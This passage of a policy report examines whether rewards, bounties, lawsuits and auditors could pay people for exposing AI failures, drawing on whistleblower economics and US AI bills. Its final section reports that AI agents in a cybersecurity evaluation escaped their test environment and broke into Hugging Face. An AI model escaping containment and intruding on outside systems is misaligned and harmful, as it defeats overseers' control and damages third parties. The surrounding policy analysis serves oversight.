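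Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed broader protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They wanted developers to promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research or suspend their accounts for it. Developers could let universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance, or set up an impartial process for appealing suspensions. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the idea.

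Criminals would also claim to be researchers, and a developer that could never suspend a suspicious account would have trouble stopping someone from extracting instructions for a weapon. Approving researchers in advance reduces that risk, but it favors people with university posts over the amateurs who find many jailbreaks.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group of colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, which would record the system and version, how to reproduce the problem and whom it could harm. It also calls for developers to accept reports about a much wider range of flaws, and for a shared center to send each report to every company the flaw might affect. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but a researcher who finds one now has to contact each developer separately.

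Shared reporting would save researchers time and make their evidence easier to compare, but it would not oblige anyone to pay them. If five developers had the same flaw, someone would also have to decide how to split the bounty, and each developer would prefer the others to pay. Anthropic's security rules already allow researchers to report similar vulnerabilities to other companies. A nondisclosure agreement like the one in OpenAI's biology program could prevent that, depending on its terms.

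## Whether rewards produce more and better reports

Bug bounties attracted a great many worthless reports once AI made them easy to write. Critics of whistleblower rewards fear that these will also attract worthless reports, while supporters say that money persuades people with real evidence to speak up when they would otherwise keep quiet. Economists have tested both claims, mostly in cases of accounting fraud and overcharging the government.

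### Who exposed 216 alleged frauds

The best-known test is a study by the finance professors Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, released as an NBER working paper in 2007 and published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets and dropped the ones that looked frivolous, mainly suits that a judge dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds, none of which reached a verdict.

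For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the problem. They credit Jonathan Weil's newspaper article with exposing Enron, because Sherron Watkins's warnings became public after the scandal had begun. Companies' own managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds. The table shows who revealed the other 152.

| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
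| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Journalists | 20 | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| SEC | 10 | 7% |
| Customers, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11% |

Short sellers and journalists account for 28 percent of the cases in Dyck and colleagues' study, though Jim Chanos told Congress that they had exposed almost all major frauds. Even the 28 percent includes a generous count for short sellers. They openly exposed only five of their 22 cases, and Dyck and colleagues assigned them the other 17 because short positions in the company had been unusually large in the months before the news broke.

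The 2007 draft gives slightly different figures, including 19 percent for employees, 16 percent for industry regulators and 14 percent for auditors. The treatment of short sellers probably explains part of the difference, since the employееs' share in the final version is 18 percent before the adjustment for short sellers. The rest presumably comes from changes to the sample and recoding of the cases. In both versions, employees are the largest group but expose fewer than one in five of these frauds.

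The evidence on rewards comes from comparing industries. Health care companies bill the government heavily, so their employees can often bring qui tam suits. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 health care frauds (41 percent), compared with 19 of the 135 in other industries (14 percent). A gap that wide would rarely arise by chance, and it remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for government regulation of an industry and the typical number of management layers in its companies.

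But 17 cases is a small sample, and if someone else had exposed two of those seven frauds, the employees' share would have been 29 percent. Some of the employees also had other reasons to talk. Weston Smith, a vice president at the hospital company HealthSouth, filed no lawsuit and wanted to limit his own legal liability. He received a 27-month sentence. Health care workers may also feel a duty to patients that staff elsewhere don't. However, the comparison group includes defense contractors such as Raytheon, whose employees can bring qui tam suits too, so the effect of rewards could be larger than the gap.

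The comparison also can't show how many frauds would have stayed hidden without rewards. An employee hoping for a reward may have reported a fraud that a journalist would have uncovered later.

Dyck and colleagues checked whether rewards encourage baseless accusations, and found that a smaller share of shareholder suits was frivolous in health care than elsewhere. They report 37 percent in health care and 58 percent in other industries, although their own counts for health care, 13 of 30, come to 43 percent. With so few health care suits, the difference between industries could be due to chance. The check is also indirect, because shareholders' lawyers filed these suits, not whistleblowers.

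Legal protection alone seemed to do little. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened it in 2002, the share of exposed frauds that employees revealed fell from 18 to 13 percent, though the later figure is based on only five employee cases.

### What happened when rewards rose

A stronger test would compare potential whistleblowers whose rewards increased with others whose rewards did not, and court rulings have made roughly that comparison possible. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studies three rulings that made qui tam suits more lucrative in some parts of the country. In 1994, for example, the federal appeals court for the western states decided that the Justice Department could not veto a settlement in a case it had declined to join. In 2002, another appeals court let relators recover more than they had asked for in their first complaint.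 The paper compares the affected districts with the rest before and after each ruling, using more than 5,000 suits filed between 1994 and 2012.

Whistleblowers filed 6.9 percent more suits where rewards had risen, and the government spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average suit. The share of suits the government joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3 percentage points. If the extra suits had been mostly meritless, both shares should have fallen.

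The results have other possible explanations. A company facing a larger penalty may settle a weak case to avoid the risk of a trial. Dey and colleagues acknowledge that the 1994 ruling could have led the government to join more cases to keep control of settlements. The third ruling they study is a doubtful example because they describe it as an appeals decision but cite a trial court, whose rulings don't bind other courts. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the fear that larger rewards mainly produce worse suits.

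They also estimated what relators gain and lose. A suit had an 18.5 percent chance of settling, the average settlement was $3.8 million, and relators received about 20 percent, so the expected reward was

0.185 × $3.8 million × 0.20 ≈ $140,000

However, relators earned up to 8.6 percent, or $6,500 a year, less than similar coworkers. At that rate, the reward would cover more than 20 years of lost income. But more than four in five suits never settled, and relators who did get paid waited four years on average. The researchers inferred income from the neighborhoods where people lived, so a relator who lost half her salary but kept her house would appear to have lost nothing.

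Even so, these outcomes are less bleak than those Dyck and colleagues report. In their sample, 82 percent of the 17 publicly named employees, who worked at large companies in major scandals, said they had been fired, forced out or given very different duties. Dey and colleagues could trace the careers of 89 relators, and about half found a job at least as good as their old one, typically after a gap of about a year.

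### Frauds that never happen

Rewards may also deter managers from committing fraud, because any employee who knows about it could profit by reporting it. A program that deters fraud well might therefore have fewer cases.

Heemin Lee used state laws to look for this effect. Between 1987 and 2010, many states passed false claims acts. Under some of them, a whistleblower could arguably earn a reward for exposing accounting fraud at any company whose shares the state's pension fund owned, because the fraud cost the fund money. Lee compared companies covered by such a law with companies that were not, and estimated that the law reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent. Chicago Booth Review's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* reports that auditors' fees fell by 5 percent, which could mean that auditors also saw less risk.

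The SEC's program is harder to study because it covered all listed companies at once, leaving none for comparison. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) uses the state laws again to create a comparison group. Companies already exposed to a state reward had less reason to change when the SEC's program began in 2011. Compared with those companies, newly exposed ones became 12 to 22 percent less likely to commit fraud.

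These are relative changes. A separate estimate by Dyck and colleagues suggests that about 11 percent of large listed companies are committing fraud at any time. If so, a 17 percent reduction means that roughly 2 in every 100 companies stop or never start. Berger and Lee also found that state laws offering larger rewards had a stronger effect, as one would expect if the money matters.

However, nobody can observe frauds that didn't happen, so Berger and Lee used a score that estimates the risk of false accounts from a company's financial statements. A company that switched to a trick the score doesn't detect would look more honest. The comparison also assumes managers knew that a state pension fund's shareholding exposed them to whistleblowers, even though the legal argument for this was fairly obscure.

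Lawyers on the business side doubt that state reward laws achieve much. In *Great Myths of State FCAs* (2018), the law firm Hogan Lovells mocks the idea that a state only has to pass a law on Medicaid fraud for whistleblowers to bring new cases. It also complains that Congress encouraged these laws without public debate, swayed by lawyers who stood to gain from them.

### How large the reward should be

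Givati (2017), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, asks what is the smallest reward that would deter a violation. Write G for what the company gains by breaking the law, S for the sanction and q for the chance that someone reports the violation and the company has to pay. Breaking the law is a bad bet for the company if

q × S > G

A larger reward raises q, because more employees find it worthwhile to report. Suppose a fraud would bring in $2 million. One employee knows about it, and her cost of reporting is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $1 million. Half of all true reports succeed.

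If the sanction is $10 million, a 20 percent chance of paying it is enough to cancel out the gain from wrongdoing. An $800,000 reward produces that chance. Half of reports succeed, so the employee's expected reward is $400,000. There is a 40 percent chance that this exceeds her cost of reporting and she reports, which makes the chance of a successful report 20 percent. If the sanction is only $4 million, the chance of paying it has to be 50 percent. She then has to report every time, which takes a reward of $2 million.

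These invented numbers illustrate Givati's conclusion that minor violations, because the law punishes them less, can require larger rewards than serious ones. The first reward is 8 percent of the sanction and the second is 50 percent. American programs pay no more than 30 percent, and a fixed percentage gives the whistleblower less when the sanction is small.

Givati also argues for paying more to people who lose more by reporting. He thinks a young employee at a startup may need a larger reward than a car worker close to retirement, who has less of a career left to damage. He also argues that the reward should be larger when true reports often fail. When he wrote, the rules that the SEC and the Internal Revenue Service used to set awards included neither factor.

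*A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2015) shows that the best policy is sometimes to offer no reward. If whistleblowers would suffer very badly, or if false reports would often succeed, the reward needed to deter wrongdoing does more harm than good. When false reports are rare, rewards are better than hiring more investigators, because a reward only moves money from one person to another, while an investigation uses up the investigator's time.

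The risk of collusion also limits the reward, which must stay below the sanction to make staged violations unprofitable. If the company keeps what it gained, the limit is lower, because staging a violation is profitable whenever the reward exceeds the sanction minus the gain. With a $4 million sanction and a $2 million gain, the limit is $2 million, the same amount needed to deter the fraud. The maximum reward of 30 percent of the sanction, $1.2 million, would not make collusion profitable but would be too small to deter the fraud.

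The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because a successful setup would look like an ordinary violation in the records.

### False reports and moral motives

Fewer than 30 percent of the qui tam suits for which Dey and colleagues obtained court records ended in a settlement, and they take this to mean that most lacked merit or strong enough evidence. Their findings suggest only that raising an existing reward didn't make the problem worse. The result could be very different for an agency that offers a reward for the first time and makes it easy to send in a tip.

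Casey and Niblett model how a reward system that runs through the courts, like the False Claims Act, can bring out better information than one that runs through an agency, like the SEC's. Filing a lawsuit takes far more effort than submitting a tip, which should discourage people with weak evidence.

Another worry is that paying people to report makes it seem less like an act of conscience, so that those who would have spoken up for free no longer do. All 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed said that money had not motivated them. Eleven cited integrity, seven public safety, seven justice, and five the fear of being blamed themselves. Only six had set out to file a qui tam suit. The others filed one after seeing a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or after family or friends encouraged them.

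The whistleblowers had received a median of $3 million after taxes and legal fees, which gave them a reason to play down the money, and Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge that some may have given answers that sounded respectable. The reward could also have mattered without motivating anyone, because many of the 26 could not have afforded to sue without a reward to share with their lawyers. Most of them thought the payment was small for what they had been through, and only 2 of the 22 who had worked for the companies they accused stayed in the industry.

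Experiments can separate the motives better than interviews. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel described illegal conduct at work to a large sample of employees and varied the legal incentives for reporting it. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), they conclude that money matters most when people don't find the conduct very shocking. When people are shocked, a reward may be unnecessary or even discourage them from reporting. But respondents were only predicting their own behavior and had nothing at stake. For *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo used real money in a laboratory game, although participants weren't risking their careers. Rewards made participants more likely to report a wrongdoer and did little to weaken their concern for what others thought of them.

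### Going over the boss's head, and waiting

A company can often fix a problem faster than a regulator can, but only if someone tells it. *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* uses the term "discouragement effect" for the fear that staff will report straight to the authorities, rather than to the company, to earn a reward.

Iwasaki (2025) models this choice and finds some support for both sides. As the outside reward grows from zero, employees become more likely to report internally. A plausible reason is that managers take a warning more seriously when the employee could profit by going elsewhere. Beyond a certain size, a larger reward makes employees less likely to report internally, and internal reports eventually stop. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018) explains that an employee who stops a crime by speaking up early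 spares herself some distress but loses the chance of a reward. If the reward is large enough, she will let the crime go ahead.

Actual rewards don't seem to have reached that size. In the interviews, 18 of the 22 insiders had first tried to solve the problem within the company. Dey and colleagues found that 897 of 1,666 employee relators had done so, and that the share of suits first reported internally did not fall when rewards rose. Their estimate makes a drop of more than 1.5 percentage points unlikely.

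But both studies include only people who eventually sued. Court records leave out employees who told a manager and saw the problem fixed, so the studies can't show whether such employees later stopped reporting internally. This omission also makes companies look worse than they are. Relators who had complained internally said their company ignored the issue in 60 percent of cases and investigated it in only 6 percent, but employees whose companies listened had less reason to sue.

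It is harder to test whether people delay reporting to let the harm and their reward grow, and none of these studies measures it. Iwasaki, quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *International Criticism of Whistleblower Rewards Shown to Be Unsubstantiated*, answers that people who care about others should report internally at once, even if they lose the reward. That may be true of them, but rewards are meant to persuade people whose conscience isn't enough. The risk that a colleague will file first is probably a better safeguard against delay, though it won't deter a lone expert who is sure that nobody else has noticed.

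### Britain's change of mind

In 2014 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority advised against copying the American programs. They saw no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They also worried about malicious reports, entrapment and damage to companies' internal reporting channels, and pointed out that only a few whistleblowers would be paid.

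The last point has held up well, as the SEC's figures show. The first was too strong even when it was made, because the health care comparison had been published four years earlier. It is weaker now that research on larger rewards and on deterrence has appeared. The concern about internal channels remains largely untested because data are lacking on the problems that companies fix quietly.

Other British agencies have since moved toward rewards. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority raised its maximum payment for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. In November 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, began offering informants 15 to 30 percent of the tax it recovers because of their tip, provided it recovers at least £1.5 million. Neither scheme pays for reports of false accounts or dangerous products. *The Inside Track* (2024) examined rewards for reporting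 economic crime more broadly.

### From billing fraud to AI failures

The research covers conduct that was already illegal, cost someone a measurable sum and left written records. Lies about an AI company's revenue, or about the accuracy of a system it sold to the government, fit that description. There is no obvious reason why rewards should work less well for exposing these lies than for exposing inflated drug prices.

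Rewards are likely to work less well when true reports are hard to tell from false ones. An investigator can check a hospital bill against the patient's chart, but a single alarming chatbot transcript doesn't show how often the failure happens. In Givati's theory, honest people then need larger rewards because their reports fail more often, but if enough false reports succeed, it is better to offer no reward at all. Agreed testing standards could therefore help more than larger payments.

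The sums that worked for billing fraud may also be too small for AI employees. An expected reward of $140,000 is nearly three years' pay for a typical employee of a listed American company, but far less than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing at OpenAI. About 70 percent of the relators in the court records were employees, so the results are weak evidence of how outsiders who test AI systems would behave, and bug bounties are better evidence.

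If Feldman and Lobel are right, money would increase reporting least when the danger is most shocking. A researcher who believes that a model could help someone start a pandemic may report it without a reward, while an engineer who notices that a product's error rate is twice the advertised figure may need one.

Rewards could lead AI developers to run fewer safety tests instead of making their models safer. Developers often decide for themselves which tests to run and how much to write down, so they could respond this way if their employees stood to earn millions by revealing bad results. Accounting has no close parallel, because a listed company has to keep books, and managers who fear whistleblowers can't simply stop recording revenue. Rewards are more likely to make models safer where a law or contract requires the tests.

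## Proposals to pay for exposing AI failures

A reward program needs rules to enforce, and some now apply to AI developers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety plans and incident reports for the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California can fine a large developer that ignores its own safety plan, but the person who reports the violation gets no share of the fine. Most people who want to help AI whistleblowers are asking for protection from retaliation rather than rewards.

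### What laws and bills offer whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a catastrophic danger, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A danger counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover lawyers' fees. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million for each safety violation.

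SB 53 also leaves out some serious dangers. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, describes a model that could help terrorists carry out attacks with conventional explosives. The paper discusses an earlier draft, but the final law has the same gap because its list of weapons covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not conventional explosives. General employment laws in New York and Illinois go further and protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to the public even if nobody broke a law.

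The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply a similar standard nationwide. It would give whistleblowers only remedies for retaliation, which the Office of Sen. Coons (2025) lists as reinstatement, back pay and compensation for damages. Unlike Grassley's 1986 revision of the False Claims Act, it would not offer them a share of any money recovered.

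In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Their amendment also covers contractors, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Developers often hire outside firms to test their models. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, warns that the original bill could leave those testers unprotected.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have forbidden frontier developers to retaliate against whistleblowers, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). In July, Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced part of that framework as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), but left out this protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires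 Critical Changes*, criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

That criticism is slightly too strong. The July bill would create a confidential channel for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over one. But officials would have to review only developers' reports, and other people who used the channel would get neither protection nor money.

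By early December, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI before it: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three and mentions no payment for whistleblowers in any of them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes plans for civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models, but doesn't mention rewards either.

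An older bill came closer to offering rewards for exposing AI failures. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has pursued companies over false claims about AI. The FTC Whistleblower Act of 2024 was meant to protect people who reported such companies and "incentivize their reporting", according to the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan Reintroduce Legislation to Safeguard Whistleblowers and Consumers* (2024). The announcement doesn't mention an amount for any reward. Schakowsky and Trahan introduced the bill in November 2024, and it expired with that Congress less than two months later.

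Even whistleblowers' advocates have not asked for rewards. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a best-practice guide published in July, does not propose an award for the information itself. It recommends doubled back pay, protection for lost equity, and temporary permission to stay in the country for foreign workers whose visas depend on their jobs. It also recommends that fines for retaliation be a share of the company's revenue and ideally go to the whistleblower. She could receive a lot of money that way, but only if the company punished her and she could prove it.

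Leaving rewards out of a proposal may make it easier to pass. LawAI points out that whistleblower protection has won support even from some prominent opponents of earlier AI regulation. Protection also doesn't require the government to collect a fine first.

### What insiders can lose

Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk in 2024 when he refused to sign a promise never to disparage the company. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

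Equity makes up much of the pay at frontier developers. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Courts would probably let a whistleblower recover equity lost through an illegal firing, but existing statutes don't explicitly mention it, so an engineer deciding whether to speak up can't be sure of getting it back.

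On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

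Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if the researchers are right, whistleblower law may not cover what they did. SB 53 protects reports to officials and to certain colleagues, and METR is neither. LawAI explains that federal trade secrets law gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity doesn't cover a conversation with an outside evaluator about a danger that breaks no law.

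Retaliation can also be hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. A reward wouldn't depend on the employer's motive, because the whistleblower would only have to prove what the company did wrong.

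### How large the penalty would have to be

If California started paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, as the SEC does, the award for a single violation of SB 53 would be at most $300,000, because the maximum penalty is $1 million. If California also copied the SEC's threshold, the whistleblower would get nothing for a single violation, because the SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million.

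Now take an insider who would lose $2 million by reporting and has a one in ten chance of success. To break even, she needs an award of

$2 million / 0.1 = $20 million

The penalty has to be about $67 million if she receives 30 percent of it, or $200 million if she receives 10 percent. The table shows what it would take to reach even $67 million under current laws and bills, none of which offers such an award.

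| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | What a $67 million penalty would take |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 67 violations |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 23 violations |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | $1 million per violation per day | One violation lasting 67 days |
| FRONTIER Act, disobeying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | One violation lasting 7 days |
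| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | Turnover of about $2.2 billion |

The FRONTIER Act's penalties accrue daily, so the total can be much larger than the stated amount. The July version would require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a developer that secretly ignored its framework for a year could in theory owe $365 million. The Great American AI Act also allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But companies often settle for far less than the maximum, as Kaiser did.

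Some employees would lose less than $2 million. For example, an Anthropic engineer who earns the median salary and expects to be out of work for a year would lose about $557,000. At the same odds, she would need an award of about $5.6 million, which would require a penalty of $19 million to $56 million.

Better protection would reduce these sums. If the law gave the first insider a 50% chance of recovering her $2 million, her expected loss would be $1 million, and the penalty needed to offset it would fall by half, to between $33 million and $100 million. This is a good reason to combine protection with rewards, but California's current penalties would still be far too small.

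### A share of larger penalties

Beri and Baker propose a government office for AI whistleblowers that would pay them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties, or more if the penalties aren't large enough to persuade people to report. They argue that AI companies can gain unusually large sums by breaking the rules and that their employees have unusually lucrative careers to lose.

Raising the percentage wouldn't do much on its own. At a 50 percent share, the insider with $2 million at stake would still need a $40 million penalty. Even if she got all of a $1 million penalty, a one in ten chance of it would be worth only $100,000. Beri and Baker accept that larger penalties matter more, and recommend making them high enough to cancel out what a company expects to gain from breaking the law.

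They studied 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on a typical case, using interviews and press reports to answer questions about the person, the wrongdoing and what followed. Most of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and at least four received death threats.

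Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 43 percent of cases, and at least 40 percent of the whistleblowers doubted that anyone would act on their report. A large reward does little to ease such doubts, because the office won't pay it if it ignores the tip. Beri and Baker therefore want the office to have more staff than the SEC's program, where critics say 30 to 50 people sort through tens of thousands of tips a year. They also want the office to accept anonymous tips.

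The sample has serious limits. It includes only people whose reports eventually succeeded, and it favors famous ones. Only 13 percent sought anonymity, for example, but people who stay anonymous are less likely to appear on the lists the sample came from. At least 87 percent of the sample had an apparent moral motive, but with only 30 cases, the true share could be from about 69 to 96 percent even if the lists were perfectly representative.

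Beri and Baker respond that Kesselheim and colleagues found similar motives among pharmaceutical whistleblowers. This is somewhat reassuring, but both studies leave out people who stayed silent.

The 30 cases alone provide little evidence about whether rewards work. Money may have been the only motive in just one, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. To assess the effect of rewards, Beri and Baker rely mainly on experiments, economic theory and the SEC's record. They acknowledge that experiments have produced conflicting results on whether money weakens moral motives.

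They also advise governments to introduce the program gradually. If governments introduced very large penalties and rewards all at once, companies might cite them to argue against other rules, such as audits. But a gradual start would keep early awards small, perhaps too small to persuade the best-paid insiders to report.

### A fund for dangers that break no law

An office that pays whistleblowers a share of penalties can't reward them for reporting a danger that is legal, because there is no penalty to share. A government could instead set up a fund that pays fixed sums. The State Department's Rewards for Justice program works roughly like this. It pays for information about terrorists and foreign hackers, and officials decide how much each tip is worth, up to a published maximum. It has paid more than $250 million to more than 125 people since 1984.

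An AI fund might pay $100,000 for evidence of a serious flaw and $5 million for evidence that a model could help someone kill thousands of people. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would charge large developers fees to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could add a levy on developers to finance the fund.

A fund could make smaller awards worthwhile, because its experts could repeat the finder's test without having to prove a violation in court. If this raised the chance of success to one in two, the insider with $2 million to lose would need an award of $4 million instead of $20 million. An outside researcher who spends $50,000 on testing and has a one in four chance of success would need only $200,000 to break even.

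The hard part is deciding what counts as a danger. A judge can compare a company's conduct with a statute, but the fund's experts would need to publish their own severity scale, and developers would lobby to influence it. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks could be a starting point, though it covers only one type of failure. The fund would also need to decide how to treat a danger the developer had already found and was trying to fix.

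Trade secrets law gives immunity to people who report crimes, but an engineer who gave the fund confidential test results about a danger that broke no law could lose that immunity. Congress would have to extend it to reports made to the fund. The fund would also need tight security, because a collection of proven ways to misuse AI models would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments.

The fund's budget would also limit how well it could meet the second condition for a worthwhile reward, that the sum grows with the harm. With $50 million a year, the fund could pay ten awards of $5 million, but it might then have nothing left for someone who discovered a far more dangerous flaw.

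### Private lawsuits with set damages

Lawmakers can also set a fixed payment for a harm and let the victims sue for it. Illinois did this in 2008 with its Biometric Information Privacy Act. If a company collects someone's fingerprints or face scan without consent, that person can claim $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or deliberately. The victim doesn't have to show any financial loss.

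Small damages per person add up when a company has millions of users. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case over software that recognized faces in users' photos, almost ten times the $67 million penalty calculated above. A similar law for AI might set damages of $1,000 for each person whose private data an AI agent leaked, so a leak affecting 100,000 people would cost the developer $100 million.

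But little of that money would reach a finder who was not also a victim. In the Facebook case, the lawyers received $97.5 million, users who filed a claim got roughly $400 each, and the three people who brought the case got $5,000 each. A Facebook engineer who had exposed the practice would have had no right to a share. Lawyers could hire people to look for AI failures, but professional rules generally forbid paying a witness a percentage of the winnings.

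Set damages can also grow out of proportion to the harm. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the restaurant chain White Castle could owe damages for every scan of an employee's fingerprint, which the company estimated could cost it more than $17 billion. The next year, the state legislature changed the law to limit each person to one payment. A national version would face another obstacle. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people who suffered no concrete harm can't sue for damages in federal court, even if Congress has set an amount.

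California's Proposition 65, a law on toxic chemicals, is a better model for paying people who find failures. Private individuals can sue a business that fails to warn the public about certain chemicals, even if they weren't harmed themselves, and they keep 25 percent of the penalty. An AI version could let anyone sue a developer that hid the results of a failed safety test, although an outsider would first need a way to learn about the test.

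### Auditors hired by developers

Paying professionals to look for problems avoids many of these difficulties. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It gives Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX until December 31 to hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

An auditor with full access can see internal test results that outsiders can't, and can report them without risking a career at the company. The auditor is also paid even if the dangers they find break no law. But an auditor earns no more for finding a problem than for missing it, a weakness that Enron and Wirecard exposed.

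The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bar the developer from making the auditor's fee depend on the result. The largest developers would also need a second type of reviewer, an independent verification organization licensed by the government. The government would revoke the organization's license if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless the organization had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

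A verifier that missed a danger could therefore lose its business, but the bill would make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of willful misconduct. The June draft also offered them a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

Other lawmakers want the people who check AI developers to be more independent of them. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) calls for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies.

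An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who pays an auditor strongly affects how honestly the auditor reports. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For about half of 473 plants, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later paid them more for accurate work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

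Measuring smoke from a chimney is much easier than judging whether an AI model is safe, so the effect might be smaller for AI. But a regulator could copy most of the arrangement by collecting fees from developers, assigning the auditors itself and paying them a bonus for each serious problem that a second team confirms.

### Who could have been paid for the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The table shows whether any existing reward could have gone to a hypothetical OpenAI engineer who noticed beforehand that the environment was not secure, a hypothetical outside researcher who worked out afterward what had gone wrong, or anyone else.

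| Existing reward | Could it have paid someone? |
|---|---|
| Short selling | Probably not. OpenAI had no listed shares, and the event was too small to move its investors' shares predictably. |
| False Claims Act | Only if OpenAI had lied to a federal customer about how it contained its models. |
| SEC award | Only if OpenAI had misled investors about this and paid more than $1 million in sanctions. |
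| Vehicle safety award | No. The program covers only vehicles and their equipment. |
| OpenAI's bug bounties | Probably not. They pay outsiders, who had no access to the test. |
| A bounty for the software the agents exploited | Possibly, for someone who had reported the flaw first, if the software's owner offered one. |

The most likely winner of the bounty is therefore a security researcher who knew nothing about OpenAI's test. She would have earned it for finding an ordinary software flaw, whether or not an AI agent ever used that flaw.

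Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether current law would have protected the engineer if she had warned the government. SB 53 would have covered her only if she had good reason to believe that OpenAI was breaking the law or that the danger could reach the catastrophic threshold. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would have given her more protection, but she would still have received no reward.

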